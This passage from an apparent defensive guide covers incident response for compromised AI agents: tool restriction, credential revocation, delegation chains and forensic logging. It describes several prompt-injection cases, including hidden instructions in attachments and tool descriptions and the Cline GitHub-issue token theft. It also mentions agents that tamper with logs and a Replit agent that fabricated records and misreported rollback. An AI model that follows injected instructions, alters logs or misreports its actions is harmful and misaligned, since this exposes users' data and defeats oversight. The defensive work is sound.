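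These experiments concern failing safeguards, not a responder's decision to withdraw a tool. The faults were temporary, no injected text was directing the agents, and several of the models date from 2024. Agents might try fewer workarounds after a clear refusal than after a service failure, but a hijacked agent might search harder for them. The results are still a reason to enforce restrictions at the mail server or database, where the same check applies to every route to an action. A refusal message can also list what the agent may still do, provided that those alternatives are restricted too.

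A restriction should also apply to actions that the assistant has already planned, so one imposed at 11:35 should cover an email planned at 11:34 but not yet sent. In 112 scripted tests, Ma and colleagues changed or withdrew an agent's authority between planning and action. A version of their program that relied on the earlier authority rejected none of the final actions, while a version that checked again at the moment of action rejected all 112.

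### The Coalition for Secure AI's containment measures

The Coalition for Secure AI lists general short-term measures, such as emergency prompt filters, rate limits, isolating components and blocking users. It then adds measures for each type of system:

| System | Containment measures |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | Validate input, lower the temperature, filter content |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history |
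| RAG system | Quarantine data sources, validate retrieval results |
| Agent | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check for least privilege |
| Agent with RAG | Combine these, with a focus on the security of interfaces |

Disabling a tool is a stronger measure than lowering the model's temperature, because it stops the action whatever the model writes. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Lowering it makes output more predictable, but a model that usually follows the hidden instruction may then follow it more consistently.

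The support assistant belongs in the last row, which does not give an order for the measures. The framework advises making forensic copies before containment, which determines part of the order. Responders can limit the mail tool at once because this destroys no evidence. Resetting memory or purging conversations can erase the text that caused the incident, so those steps should wait until someone has made a copy.

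### The coalition's sample prompt-injection playbook

The framework also contains six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format whose steps people or software can carry out. The prompt-injection playbook first scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds one, the next step depends on where it found it.

| Where the injection was | Response |
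|---|---|
| User input | Suspend the session and have a person review its history |
| Retrieved content | Validate more strictly, re-rank or remove the retrieved text |
| Agent configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review |

In all three cases the playbook then alerts the security team, logs the incident and ends. For retrieved content, no step removes a tool, revokes a credential or pauses a session. The playbook labels that response "remediation" and the other two "containment".

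Suppose the scan recognises the attachment at 11:30. The new ranking might keep the passage out of later answers, but sessions that have already read it can still send mail, and the second agent's noon job is still scheduled. The system responds more strongly to a forbidden request typed by a customer, which affects one session, than to a document that can reach hundreds of sessions.

The scan may also miss the attachment. If the text matches no known template, the playbook ends without alerting anyone. Khodayari and colleagues found that a few dozen templates account for most injections on the public web, so a scan for them should catch many crude attempts. But someone who writes an instruction for one company's support desk has little reason to reuse those templates.

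Other parts of the framework supply some of the missing measures. A playbook for manipulated retrieval data calls for temporarily removing the suspect item from the index, and one for memory attacks calls for suspending access to the affected part of memory. A playbook for stolen cloud credentials calls for revoking them. None of the six playbooks includes disabling an individual tool, although the framework's list for agents begins with that measure. A company that adapts the prompt-injection playbook should put tool restriction before the re-ranking step, and should trigger it on suspicious actions as well as suspicious text.

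### Microsoft's playbook for changed tools

Microsoft published a playbook on 30 June 2026 for incidents in which the harmful text is in a tool's description. An agent reads this description to decide when and how to use the tool. (Microsoft's other playbook that month, as TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports, deals with reconstructing events from records.)

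In Microsoft's example, a finance team approves an outside service that its agent uses to check suppliers' bank details. Later, a developer at the service hides an instruction in the tool's description, leaving its name and visible summary unchanged. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent summarises the last 30 unpaid invoices and sends the summary along with the bank check. The service returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice data to the attacker.

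Removing the agent's mail tool would not prevent this leak, because the data leaves through the tool with the changed description. A list of approved servers would not prevent it either, because the service is already on the list. The controls in Microsoft's playbook that come closest to preventing it inspect the contents of each tool call for sensitive data and require a person's approval for access to financial records. Microsoft also recommends switching off the "Allow all" setting for tool connections and reviewing a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt.

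Although the post is presented as help with containment, most of its advice is about preparation, and it has no explicit step for disconnecting the service once someone discovers the change. Responders should disconnect the service first, then compare the live description with the approved copy and treat every session that loaded the new version as exposed. Restoring the old description while leaving the service connected would be risky, because whoever changed it may be able to change it again.

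The coalition's sample playbook includes steps for handling a harmful text during an incident but none for restricting tools. Microsoft's playbook restricts tools but gives little guidance on what to do once one proves malicious.

### Full shutdown or restriction

Shutting down the whole system delays all its tasks, but responders need to know less about how the attack works than they do to restrict specific tools and sources. A restriction can miss a channel nobody has listed. Even a shutdown may not contain the attack if queued jobs survive it.

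Extending the earlier estimate of a false alarm's cost shows how certain a restriction needs to be. A shutdown delays 152 more replies an hour than the hold on mail to unfamiliar addresses. *p* is again the probability of a real compromise, *L* the cost of a leak and *D* the cost of a late reply. Let *q* be the share of leaks that the restriction stops, and assume generously that a shutdown stops them all. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

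(1 − *q*) × *p* × 1.2 × *L* < 152 × *D*

At even odds, if a leak is as bad as 1,000 late replies, the restriction has to stop at least 75% of leaks to be a better choice than shutting down. If a leak is as bad as 10,000 late replies, it has to stop about 97.5%. A company holding medical records should therefore shut down sooner than one holding parcel numbers, even if both have the same tools and the same evidence.

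How quickly a team can contain an agent depends on preparation. Shutting it down may take one command, while limiting what its mail tool can do may require writing and testing code. But deciding to shut it down can take longer than running the command. In the coalition's example of how to divide responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and engineers consult legal staff first. A company could let the engineer on duty restrict a tool without that consultation, because the step is smaller and easy to reverse.

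Responders can also combine the two. A Microsoft security post on AI incidents recommends fixing them in stages, since they need both swift action and thorough review. The support desk could hold suspicious mail within minutes and decide on a shutdown once it knows more. While the restricted assistant keeps running, responders can use each blocked message to identify a session that was still following the instruction.

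Shutdown is better than restriction when the answers themselves can cause serious harm, as with medical advice, when the company has no control point outside the model, or when the responders cannot list the agent's tools. Responders should switch from restriction to shutdown if a blocked attempt shows a route they did not know about.

### The support assistant at 11:35

At 11:35 the responders have the alert and a hold on mail to unfamiliar addresses, but they have not yet found the attachment. They can keep the assistant running with these changes:

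| Part of the assistant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tickets | Stays | The desk cannot work without it |
| Outgoing mail | Stays, but only to the address on the customer's record | Blocks the unknown domain and any other new address |
| Record lookup | Stays, but only for the customer who opened the ticket | Keeps other customers' data out of the reply |
| Job queue | Goes | The second agent has its own mail account, outside the hold |
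| Document search | Stays, without ticket attachments | Strangers write the attachments |
| Adding attachments to the index | Goes | Keeps further harmful passages out |
| Saved answers and search results | Go, after someone copies them | They may repeat text from a harmful passage |

The mail and lookup limits have to be used together, because an attacker who is a customer also has a permitted address. If the engineers can't narrow the lookup within a few minutes, they should remove it and have staff handle the tickets that require it.

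With the queue off, the assistant can create no new jobs, and the noon job waits with the rest.

Sessions already in progress may have the attachment in their prompts, so the engineers end them and restart the tickets. The new sessions lose any useful information in past attachments, so some answers will be worse. That might be a reason to restore attachments that staff have checked.

The assistant could still mislead a customer, for example if a new ticket contains a hidden instruction to recommend a fraudulent website. A simple rule can remove links to sites the company does not run, but it would not catch false statements in the text. Staff could read a sample of replies, such as one in ten, which would be 16 an hour.

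If a new session tries to write to the unknown domain after these changes, the cause is probably something other than the attachments, perhaps the ticket itself, a saved note or an altered system prompt. The hold would still catch the message, and the responders would know to widen the search.

The limits on the assistant's tools apply only to requests that pass through the company's own program. Anyone who has copied the assistant's access token can still use it to connect directly to the customer database until the token expires.

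## Revoking credentials

To stop someone who has copied the support assistant's access token, the company has to make the customer database itself refuse the token. If the company only revokes the token at the login service that issued it, the database may go on accepting it for up to an hour.

### The credentials an agent holds

| Credential | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Identifies the program to a service, often indefinitely | Somebody deletes it at that service |
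| Access token | Opens a service for a short time (60 minutes at the support desk) | It expires, or the service learns of a revocation |
| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens | Somebody revokes it at the login service |
| User's delegated permission | Lets the agent act for a person, for example in their mailbox | The user or an administrator removes consent |
| Secret in the agent's context | Opens whatever the secret protects | Somebody changes it at the service that accepts it |

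Revoking a credential is more urgent if the model could read it. If code outside the model attaches the token to each request, a hidden instruction can make the agent misuse the token through its tools but cannot make it send the token to anyone. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, recommend keeping keys in a separate module that contacts services on the agent's behalf and reports only whether the request succeeded. This protection fails if the agent can read its own runtime environment, as the AgentCore agents could. Responders who can't rule that out should assume someone has a copy of the token.

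A password that the agent read in a document or chat takes more work to revoke, because copies of it may be in logs, saved memory and outgoing messages. Responders have to search the exposed sessions for such secrets and change each one on every system that accepts it. Deleting the transcript does not help if the password has already left the company.

Delegated permissions are easiest to withdraw when the agent has its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users' and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. A company can then cut off the agent without locking out the employee, and can tell from its logs which of the two acted.

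### Revoking, rotating, expiring and removing consent

Revoking a credential means telling its issuer to stop accepting it before it expires. Rotating a credential means issuing a replacement and withdrawing the old one. If a company issues the replacement but doesn't withdraw the old credential, both will work, and an attacker may hold the old one. Expiry happens automatically at a time the issuer set. Removing consent withdraws the permission used to issue the agent's tokens, so the agent can't get new ones, but it may still be able to use those it has.

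South adds de-provisioning, which deletes the agent's identity from every connected system. If the company only revokes the credentials, the identity may keep its registration and trust relationships, which South calls a dormant but persistent threat.

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires login services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a company revokes a refresh token, a login service that supports both should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same permission. If the company revokes an access token, the service may leave the refresh token valid. An engineer who revokes only the assistant's access token at 11:35 may find that the assistant has used its refresh token to get a new one by 11:36.

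The login service also returns the same success code when somebody tries to revoke an invalid token, since that token already doesn't work. An engineer who pastes the wrong string could see a success message while the real token stays valid.

### Why a revoked token keeps working

Many access tokens are self-contained. The token lists who may use it, for what and until when, and the login service adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce. A system that receives the token, such as a customer database, checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the login service. This is fast, but the database never sees that a token has been revoked, so it accepts the token until it expires.

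Suppose the login service issued the assistant's token at 11:20 and an engineer revokes it at 11:35. The signature is still valid and the token doesn't expire until 12:20, so the database accepts it for another 45 minutes. A thief who requested ten records a second could copy 27,000 in that time.

Insinuator (2026) describes an administrator who disables a compromised account in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and revokes its sessions. The command affects only refresh tokens, so an access token that the attacker already holds can work for up to 90 more minutes. Wong (2025) describes a similar gap of up to an hour in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, before the company introduced a faster revocation method.

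The alternative is a token that contains only a reference number. The database has to look up the number with the login service on every request, and the lookup fails as soon as somebody revokes the token.

### Four remedies and their costs

Online checks close most of the gap between revoking a token and services rejecting it. Even a service that accepts signed tokens can check with the login service whether a token is still active, which *JWT Response* (Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, 2025) calls introspection. Each check adds a network request and makes the service depend on the login service being available. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is acceptable in most cases.

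Shortening token lifetimes requires no change to the database. A five-minute token issued at 11:34 would stop working at 11:39, but the assistant would have to renew its token 12 times an hour instead of once. According to its documentation, Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

Shared security signals let the login service warn other services about a compromised account. In Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, services such as Exchange Online and SharePoint subscribe to these warnings and can refuse a token before it expires. The warning usually arrives almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. Because Microsoft relies on the warnings, it lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes this long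 lifetime as reasonable if all applications take part. Microsoft's compatibility tables still show gaps, for example between Office's web apps and Exchange Online. Removing an account from a group can take up to a day to take effect, so an administrator who needs to cut off access quickly should revoke the account's sessions explicitly.

A limit on how many times a credential can be used caps how much an attacker can do, instead of how long it takes to stop them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compared such a limit with other approaches in a simulation. In one scenario, a single agent made 100 requests per time step after the company had revoked its credential. In another, ten slower agents had passed authority along a chain.

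| Approach | Unauthorised requests, one fast agent | Unauthorised requests, ten slower agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the token to expire | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Check with the issuer at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Send a warning to every agent | 500 | 14.9 |
| Limit the number of uses | 50 | 32.3 |

The use limit was far better for the fast agent, but for the slower agents, whose tokens had only 20 steps left, it was no better than waiting for the tokens to expire. The limit was 50 uses in the first scenario and 60 in the second. These results mostly restate the formulas behind the simulation, because the fast agent's behaviour involved no randomness. Parakhin reports an exact match with theory, but the figure of 2,400 fits the formula only if the network delay is one step, and the scenario specifies a delay of five.

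Limiting a token to 50 uses adds a renewal to 2% of requests, and limiting it to 10 adds one to 10%. If the support assistant looks up one record per ticket, a 50-use token would last about 19 minutes in ordinary work, and a thief could read at most 50 records with it. The database would have to count the uses, because a thief would not enforce the limit. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) issues a separate token for each action, which the receiving service accepts only once.

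Parakhin concedes that limiting the number of requests does not limit their harm, since if the limit is 50, an attacker can choose the 50 most harmful. None of the four remedies takes back what an agent has already read. If a customer's record is in a session's prompt, the agent can still email it after the database has cut off the agent's access.

When a company has none of these remedies in place, responders can set the database and the mail server to reject every request made under the assistant's identity, even if its token is still valid. They could also replace the key the login service uses to sign tokens. Once every service stopped accepting the old key, this would invalidate all the company's existing tokens and log out people who had nothing to do with the incident.

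### Delegation chains

An agent that passes work to another agent may also pass on some of its authority. South describes two ways to do this. The agent can request a narrower token from the login service, which gives the service a record of every link in the chain but adds a delay. Some newer token formats instead let an agent make a narrower copy of its own token without contacting another system. If a user then revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear mechanism for passing the revocation down the chain, a problem South calls largely unsolved.

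Ordinary OAuth tokens don't record the chain of delegation. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that when one agent delegates to a specialist and the specialist calls a tool, the tool's server can verify only the specialist. At the support desk, a courier company's server might receive a valid request from the second agent and have no way to tell that the assistant had delegated the task.

If the company revokes only the assistant's token, a token that the second agent derived from it may keep working. *Agent Control Protocol* therefore invalidates every token that descends from the revoked one. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token carry a reference to its parent, so a service can check the whole chain before it acts. The check takes longer as the chain grows.

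Cancelling every descendant can also stop unrelated work. The second agent also works for the billing department, on billing's own authority, and cutting it off would stop invoices that have nothing to do with the compromise. But leaving it alone isn't safe either. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared worker can carry the withdrawn authority forward under cover of its other permissions.

### VERA's rule for withdrawing a delegation

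Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule for who should lose access. They treat delegations as a network of links that starts from a few trusted sources. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a source. If *G* is the whole network and *e* is the link that the company withdraws, then

*agents that lose authority* = *reach*(*G*) − *reach*(*G* without *e*)

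Here *reach* means the set of agents that some path leads to. An agent loses its authority only if every path to it included the withdrawn link.

Suppose the company authorises both the assistant and a billing program, each of which delegates to the second agent, and the second agent delegates to the courier's agent. If the company revokes the assistant's delegation to the second agent, the second agent and the courier's agent keep their access through the billing program. Without the billing program, both would lose access.

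The paper derives five requirements from this idea:

1. A revocation names one delegation, not a whole credential or everything below it.
2. An agent with another valid path stays active.
3. An agent with no remaining path loses access, even if it belongs to another organisation.
4. Each service can check the result from signed evidence it already holds.
5. The system works out simultaneous revocations together.

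The fifth requirement is easy to overlook. If the company withdraws the assistant's delegation and billing's delegation at the same time, the second agent has no path left, although either withdrawal alone would leave it with one. A program that calculates the withdrawals separately and combines the answers would therefore revoke nothing. In random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases Liu and colleagues sampled.

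They also recorded delegations in 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's tests, and ran each combination 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The researchers then ran 1,960 tests, withdrawing a single link in each. Revoking everything below the link gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within the organisation that withdrew the link was right in 49.0%, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where agents in another organisation should also have lost authority. VERA was right every time, but the researchers used its rule to define the right answer, so that score shows only that the program applied the rule correctly. The failures of the other methods are more informative, though the researchers wrote the workflows themselves. They also extracted 47 workflow diagrams from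 28 outside applications, and 31 of these contained a shared agent.

The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signed evidence takes nearly half a second. A service does this once per revocation, not at every request.

VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so an action that needs two approvals would require a different rule. It determines which agents keep their authority but not which jobs they may finish, so it would leave the second agent active with the assistant's noon job still in its queue. VERA also leaves it to other software to notify every service of a revocation.

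### Eight gateways, four of which never heard

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies that delivery problem. Large systems often place gateways between agents and their tools. A gateway is a program that stores a copy of the agent's permissions and checks each request against it. A revocation has to pass through six stages before it takes full effect.

| Stage | What has happened |
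|---|---|
| Issued | The login service has recorded the revocation |
| Queued | A notice is ready to go out |
| Acknowledged | A receiving server has confirmed that the notice arrived |
| Stored | The receiving server has verified and saved the notice |
| Enforced | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and has sent a receipt |
| Effect prevented | No forbidden action has taken effect during the period that somebody watched |

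The researchers set up two receiving servers, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked the connection between one server and its gateways, then revoked the agent's access. Both servers acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, so the login service recorded a successful delivery, but the four gateways behind the blocked connection kept accepting requests. Of 225 test calls, 112 went through and changed real files or database rows. The same 112 went through in all 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the experiment on a second set of machines. No calls went through when the connection worked.

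The share of 112 in 225 reflects the design, which assigned that many calls to the four isolated gateways. The experiment didn't measure how often such a break happens. It showed that everything the login service could observe looked the same in both situations, so no console that relies on delivery reports can tell them apart.

Another test used a live GPT-4.1 mini agent that could choose its next step after each result. With revocation working, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the connection blocked, it made 344 more calls over 20 runs. All of them went through, and 145 changed something. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks across the whole experiment, so these figures show only what an agent attempts and can't be used to estimate what a competent one would achieve.

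The login service does not resend the notice automatically, because the notice is already marked as delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore recommend collecting a receipt from every gateway and then checking the affected services' own records for later actions. This works only for the gateways on the company's list.

### Cline, where somebody deleted the wrong token

In February 2026, somebody published an altered command-line version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, on npm, a public registry of software packages. They used a token that the company behind Cline thought it had revoked. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan, gives the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had reported the underlying flaw.

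The trouble began with a Claude-based agent that sorted problem reports on GitHub, where Cline's developers share their code. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so a report could contain instructions that the agent would carry out. The agent had narrow permissions, but it shared a storage area with the nightly release process, which held the publishing tokens. An attacker could use that area to get from the agent to the release process.

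| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline sets up the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Adnan Khan reports the flaw privately, and gets no substantive reply to this or to three later attempts |
| 9 February | He publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts rotating tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells him that they hold working tokens for npm and OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions; he forwards the message to Cline |
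| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all earlier tokens |
| 17 February, 03:26 Pacific time | Somebody publishes an altered version 2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 Pacific time | Cline publishes a clean version 2.4.0, and revokes the right token that day |

The altered package was available for about eight hours. Its only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found the main program identical.

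Rizwan explains that during the rotation on 9 February somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked the organisation's token page on npm, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed token was still valid. Nobody seems to have tried the token itself, even after the anonymous warning. In its correction to Adnan Khan, the company accepted that it should have investigated his warning more carefully instead of treating the rotation as complete.

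The token was meant for nightly test releases, but anyone who held it could also publish a final release, because npm ties permissions to a package and Cline used the same package for both.

Cline has since removed the AI sorting agent and no longer uses shared storage in any process that handles publishing credentials. Cline has no long-lived npm tokens left, because npm now accepts its releases only from a verified run of its release process, with a signed record of the source code. Staff who rotate a credential must now test that the old one fails or match its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs said in The Hacker News (2026) that package maintainers who adopt the verified method should also switch off publishing with traditional tokens, since an old token would otherwise still work.

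Cline and Endor Labs rate the incident's impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects that a breach of this kind is as severe as any. The harm that followed was low, as Cline says, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malicious code, and nothing on Cline's side prevented this for eight days after the failed rotation.

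How the token was stolen is less certain. Bargury recovered a deleted problem report from 28 January, 12 days before Adnan Khan went public, that contained an injection. Its text resembled tests that Adnan Khan had run in a copy of Cline's code, which he confirmed had been public. Bargury concludes with high confidence that an unknown person copied the technique, stole the token and later published the package, probably as a demonstration. Adnan Khan only presumes that the publisher exploited the same flaw, and the post-mortem does not establish how the publisher got the token. Bargury could not recover the attacker's deleted scripts, so the link between the injection and the altered package is likely but unproven.

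If Bargury's dates are right, removing the agent on 9 February closed the entry point after the token had been stolen, so only revoking the token could have prevented the events of 17 February. The anonymous emailer's claim about OpenVSX is unconfirmed. Cline says it rotated the OpenVSX token correctly, and its audit found no unauthorised releases there.

### Trying the old credentials

At the support desk, the responders want to keep the restricted assistant running while they cut off anyone who may hold its old credentials. They can do this in five steps:

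1. Make the customer database and the mail server refuse the assistant's old identity.
2. Revoke its refresh token as well as its access token, and remove the permission behind them.
3. Restart the assistant under a new identity that has only the restricted permissions.
4. Change every password or key that appeared in an exposed session.
5. Try the old credentials against each service.

The new identity matters because a block on the old one would also stop any new token issued in its name. It also avoids a delay if the alert turns out to be false. According to Microsoft's documentation, Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise an account that an administrator has disabled and re-enabled, long enough to hold up about 100 of the desk's replies.

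The engineer should save the token's identifier before revoking the token. The request that tests whether the revoked token still works should come from outside the assistant's program, because that program might block the request before it reaches the database. A similar request with the new credentials should succeed. If both requests fail, the database may be down.

The engineer also has to run the test before the old access token expires at 12:20, because a refusal after that would not show whether the block had worked. If the engineer tries the token at 11:40 and the database returns a record, the company still has 40 minutes in which a better block would help.

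## Preserving logs and retrieval traces

Restarting the support assistant under a new identity shuts out anyone who copied its old token, but it also ends the sessions in progress. If the company does not log prompts, the restart erases the prompts from those sessions, which existed only in the program's memory. The responders need evidence for nearly all their remaining work, from confirming how many sessions were exposed to finding the attachment.

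### The evidence a run leaves

To reconstruct a run, responders have to know what the model received, what it asked for and what happened as a result.

| Evidence | What it shows | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts and raw outputs | The text the model received and wrote at each step | A summary leaves out the hidden sentence |
| Model and settings versions | Which model, system prompt, tools and search settings were live | Responders blame a document for a change that came with an update |
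| Retrieved passages, with document version and rank | What the search added to the prompt | Somebody edits the file, and the original wording is gone |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | What the agent requested and what it got back | The log says "mail sent" but not to whom |
| Memory state | Which notes a session loaded or changed | The attachment looks like the only source |
| Identities | Which user, agent and credential stood behind each step | The second agent's mail looks like the billing department's |
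| The receiving services' own records | What took effect outside the agent | Responders have only the agent's side of the story |

The agent's trajectory log records its prompts, outputs and tool calls in order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised agent may manipulate its logs to hide what it did. The last row of the table provides a check on the trajectory log, because the support assistant can send mail but cannot edit the mail server's records.

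Logging every prompt in full takes a lot of space, because each prompt repeats the earlier ones. If each of 20 steps adds the same amount of text, the 20 prompts contain 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 portions, only 20 of them different. A company can instead save each portion once and log the order in which the program assembled them. It then also has to log each time the program replaced a long prompt with a shorter one, or nobody will be able to rebuild the later prompts.

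### A retrieval trace for the support assistant

Suppose session 272 of the morning sent one of the three messages, at 10:42. Its retrieval trace lists five passages. This is the entry for the third, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 272 | Which run made this search? |
| Time | 10:41:50 | Did the search come before the message? |
| Identity | Support assistant, for the customer on the ticket | For whom was it searching, and what could it see? |
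| Search text | "refund for late parcel" | What did the assistant look for? |
| Index version | 10:30 | Which passages could the search have found? |
| Search settings | Embedding model 3, best five, no filter | Would the same search give the same ranking today? |
| Passage | Second passage of attachment 88 | Which text came back, and from which file? |
| Document version | Fingerprint of the file as indexed at 09:00 | Is today's file the one the assistant read? |
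| Rank and score | Third, 0.81 | How closely did the passage match the question? |
| Placed in the prompt | Yes, in full | Did the model receive it? |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that a program calculates from the file's content. Changing a single character gives a different value, so responders can use the hash in the trace to tell whether somebody has edited the attachment since 09:00, which they could not do from the file's name alone.

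The last field matters because some systems retrieve more passages than they put in the prompt, or truncate long ones. A passage that was retrieved but never reached the prompt did not expose the session. Investigators need the trajectory log to tell whether the model followed a passage it did receive.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging fetched documents but does not mention their version or rank. Its advice to preserve the state of the vector database partly makes up for this, because if somebody has since deleted a passage, its number in the trace is useless without a copy of the index. Such a copy is usually small. If each of the 200,000 vectors consists of 1,000 four-byte numbers, they take up 0.8 gigabytes, and the text of the passages probably adds less.

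### Why a rerun cannot replace the record

Giving the assistant the same ticket again can't reliably fill a gap in the records. Only one in four of the exposed sessions sent mail to the unknown domain. At that rate, a single rerun would send nothing 75% of the time, and five reruns would all send nothing 24% of the time. A rerun that does send the message shows that the model can follow the passage, but not that it did so in session 272. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises keeping the model's raw output.

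The model's randomness is only one reason an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, fixed every condition they could control and still could not make an agent behave identically each time. The program assembles each prompt from notes and files that change over time, and outside services give different answers at different times. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or edit a file of tasks that it checks periodically. An investigator who knows only about scheduled jobs would miss a reminder stored in the task file.

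Rerunning the agent can also send real mail, queue real jobs and save new notes, so any test should run on a copy that cannot reach live services.

An agent's account of what happened may be false, because models write fluent explanations whether or not they are true. In a case involving Replit, a coding platform, the agent falsely claimed that nobody could roll back its changes, and it fabricated records. Asking the agent also adds its answer to the session that responders are trying to preserve. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours of an AI incident, advises responders not to ask the agent for its reasons at that stage.

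### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert examined which traces of an agent's behaviour an investigator could recover from the disk. The agent was OpenClaw, the program that the altered Cline package installed. It runs on the user's own computer or server, takes requests through chat services such as Telegram, and can send mail and run commands.

The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. Then, on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, they carried out a series of actions one at a time, from installing OpenClaw to talking with the agent, and copied the whole disk after each one. A program compared each copy with the previous one and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared or changed. The researchers filtered out changes caused by the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against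 what they had typed in.

Nearly all the agent's data was in one hidden folder. They sorted it into five categories:

| Category | Question | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent decide? | Reasoning text in the session transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings, older copies of the settings, personality files |
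| Knowledge and recall | What did it know? | Daily notes, long-term memory, a searchable index of both |
| Communication | Who talked to it, and what could they see? | Messages, attachments, details of the chat channel |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls with results, scheduled jobs and their history |

The session transcript was the most informative source, because it covers most of these categories in a single file. A shared identifier links each tool call to its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators can still read it.

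When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old, so restarting a misbehaving agent on Monday may delete Friday's logs. These logs can contain the list of tools available to the model, which the session files do not keep reliably. An entry in the register of sub-agents, the helpers that the main agent starts for smaller tasks, may disappear an hour after it is created.

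A sub-agent's transcript can also be misleading, because it labels the task from the main agent as a message from the user. If the support desk's second agent kept its log the same way, the injected noon job would look like a customer's request.

OpenClaw does not save the complete prompt that the model received, which is the first item in the table of evidence. Investigators have to approximate it from the transcript and the memory files. Even that fails if a person edited a memory file directly, since the transcript records only the agent's changes. The reasoning text is also incomplete, because Anthropic and Google return a summary of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research showing that models' stated reasoning often omits what influenced their answers.

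The researchers tested their five categories on evidence that others had recovered from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, and from ChatGPT's mobile app. Everything fitted, but this was a weak test because the categories are so broad. The comparison was more useful for showing gaps in the evidence. The AutoGen investigators had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions, partly because newer versions of AutoGen no longer supported the runtime logging and partly because nobody had looked for such evidence.

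The study covers one version of one agent on one operating system, and it leaves out main memory and network traffic. OpenClaw was changing rapidly during the study, so the file locations may go out of date sooner than the categories.

### Proof that a record is unaltered

Anyone who controls the agent's computer can edit a transcript. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a tool call that appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript is a sign of tampering. However, those logs may be gone after a day. A tamper-evident record lets investigators detect an edit without a second copy of the log.

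Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, built one for agents that delegate tasks through the A2A protocol. Such agents may belong to different companies, so an investigator may be unable to log in to all the systems involved and will have to work from saved files. The program creates the record in four steps:

1. It saves selected events, such as a request or a reply, as separate records.
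2. It works out the links between records, for example which agent invoked which capability in which exchange.
3. It calculates a fingerprint for every record and link, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, called the root.
4. It signs the root with a private key, together with details of the incident. The signed result is a receipt.

With four fingerprints *h*₁ to *h*₄ and a hash function *H*, the calculation is

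*root* = *H*( *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

If somebody changes one letter of the third record, *h*₃, the second inner value and the root all change, and the root no longer matches the receipt. When the number of fingerprints is odd, the program pairs the last one with itself. Three fingerprints would then give the same root as those three with the last one repeated, so the receipt also covers a fingerprint of the entire file.

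A separate program, the verifier, checks the receipt and the fingerprints and rejects the trace if they don't match. If they do match, it then checks the content against rules, such as a company policy that forbids agents from fetching certain web addresses.

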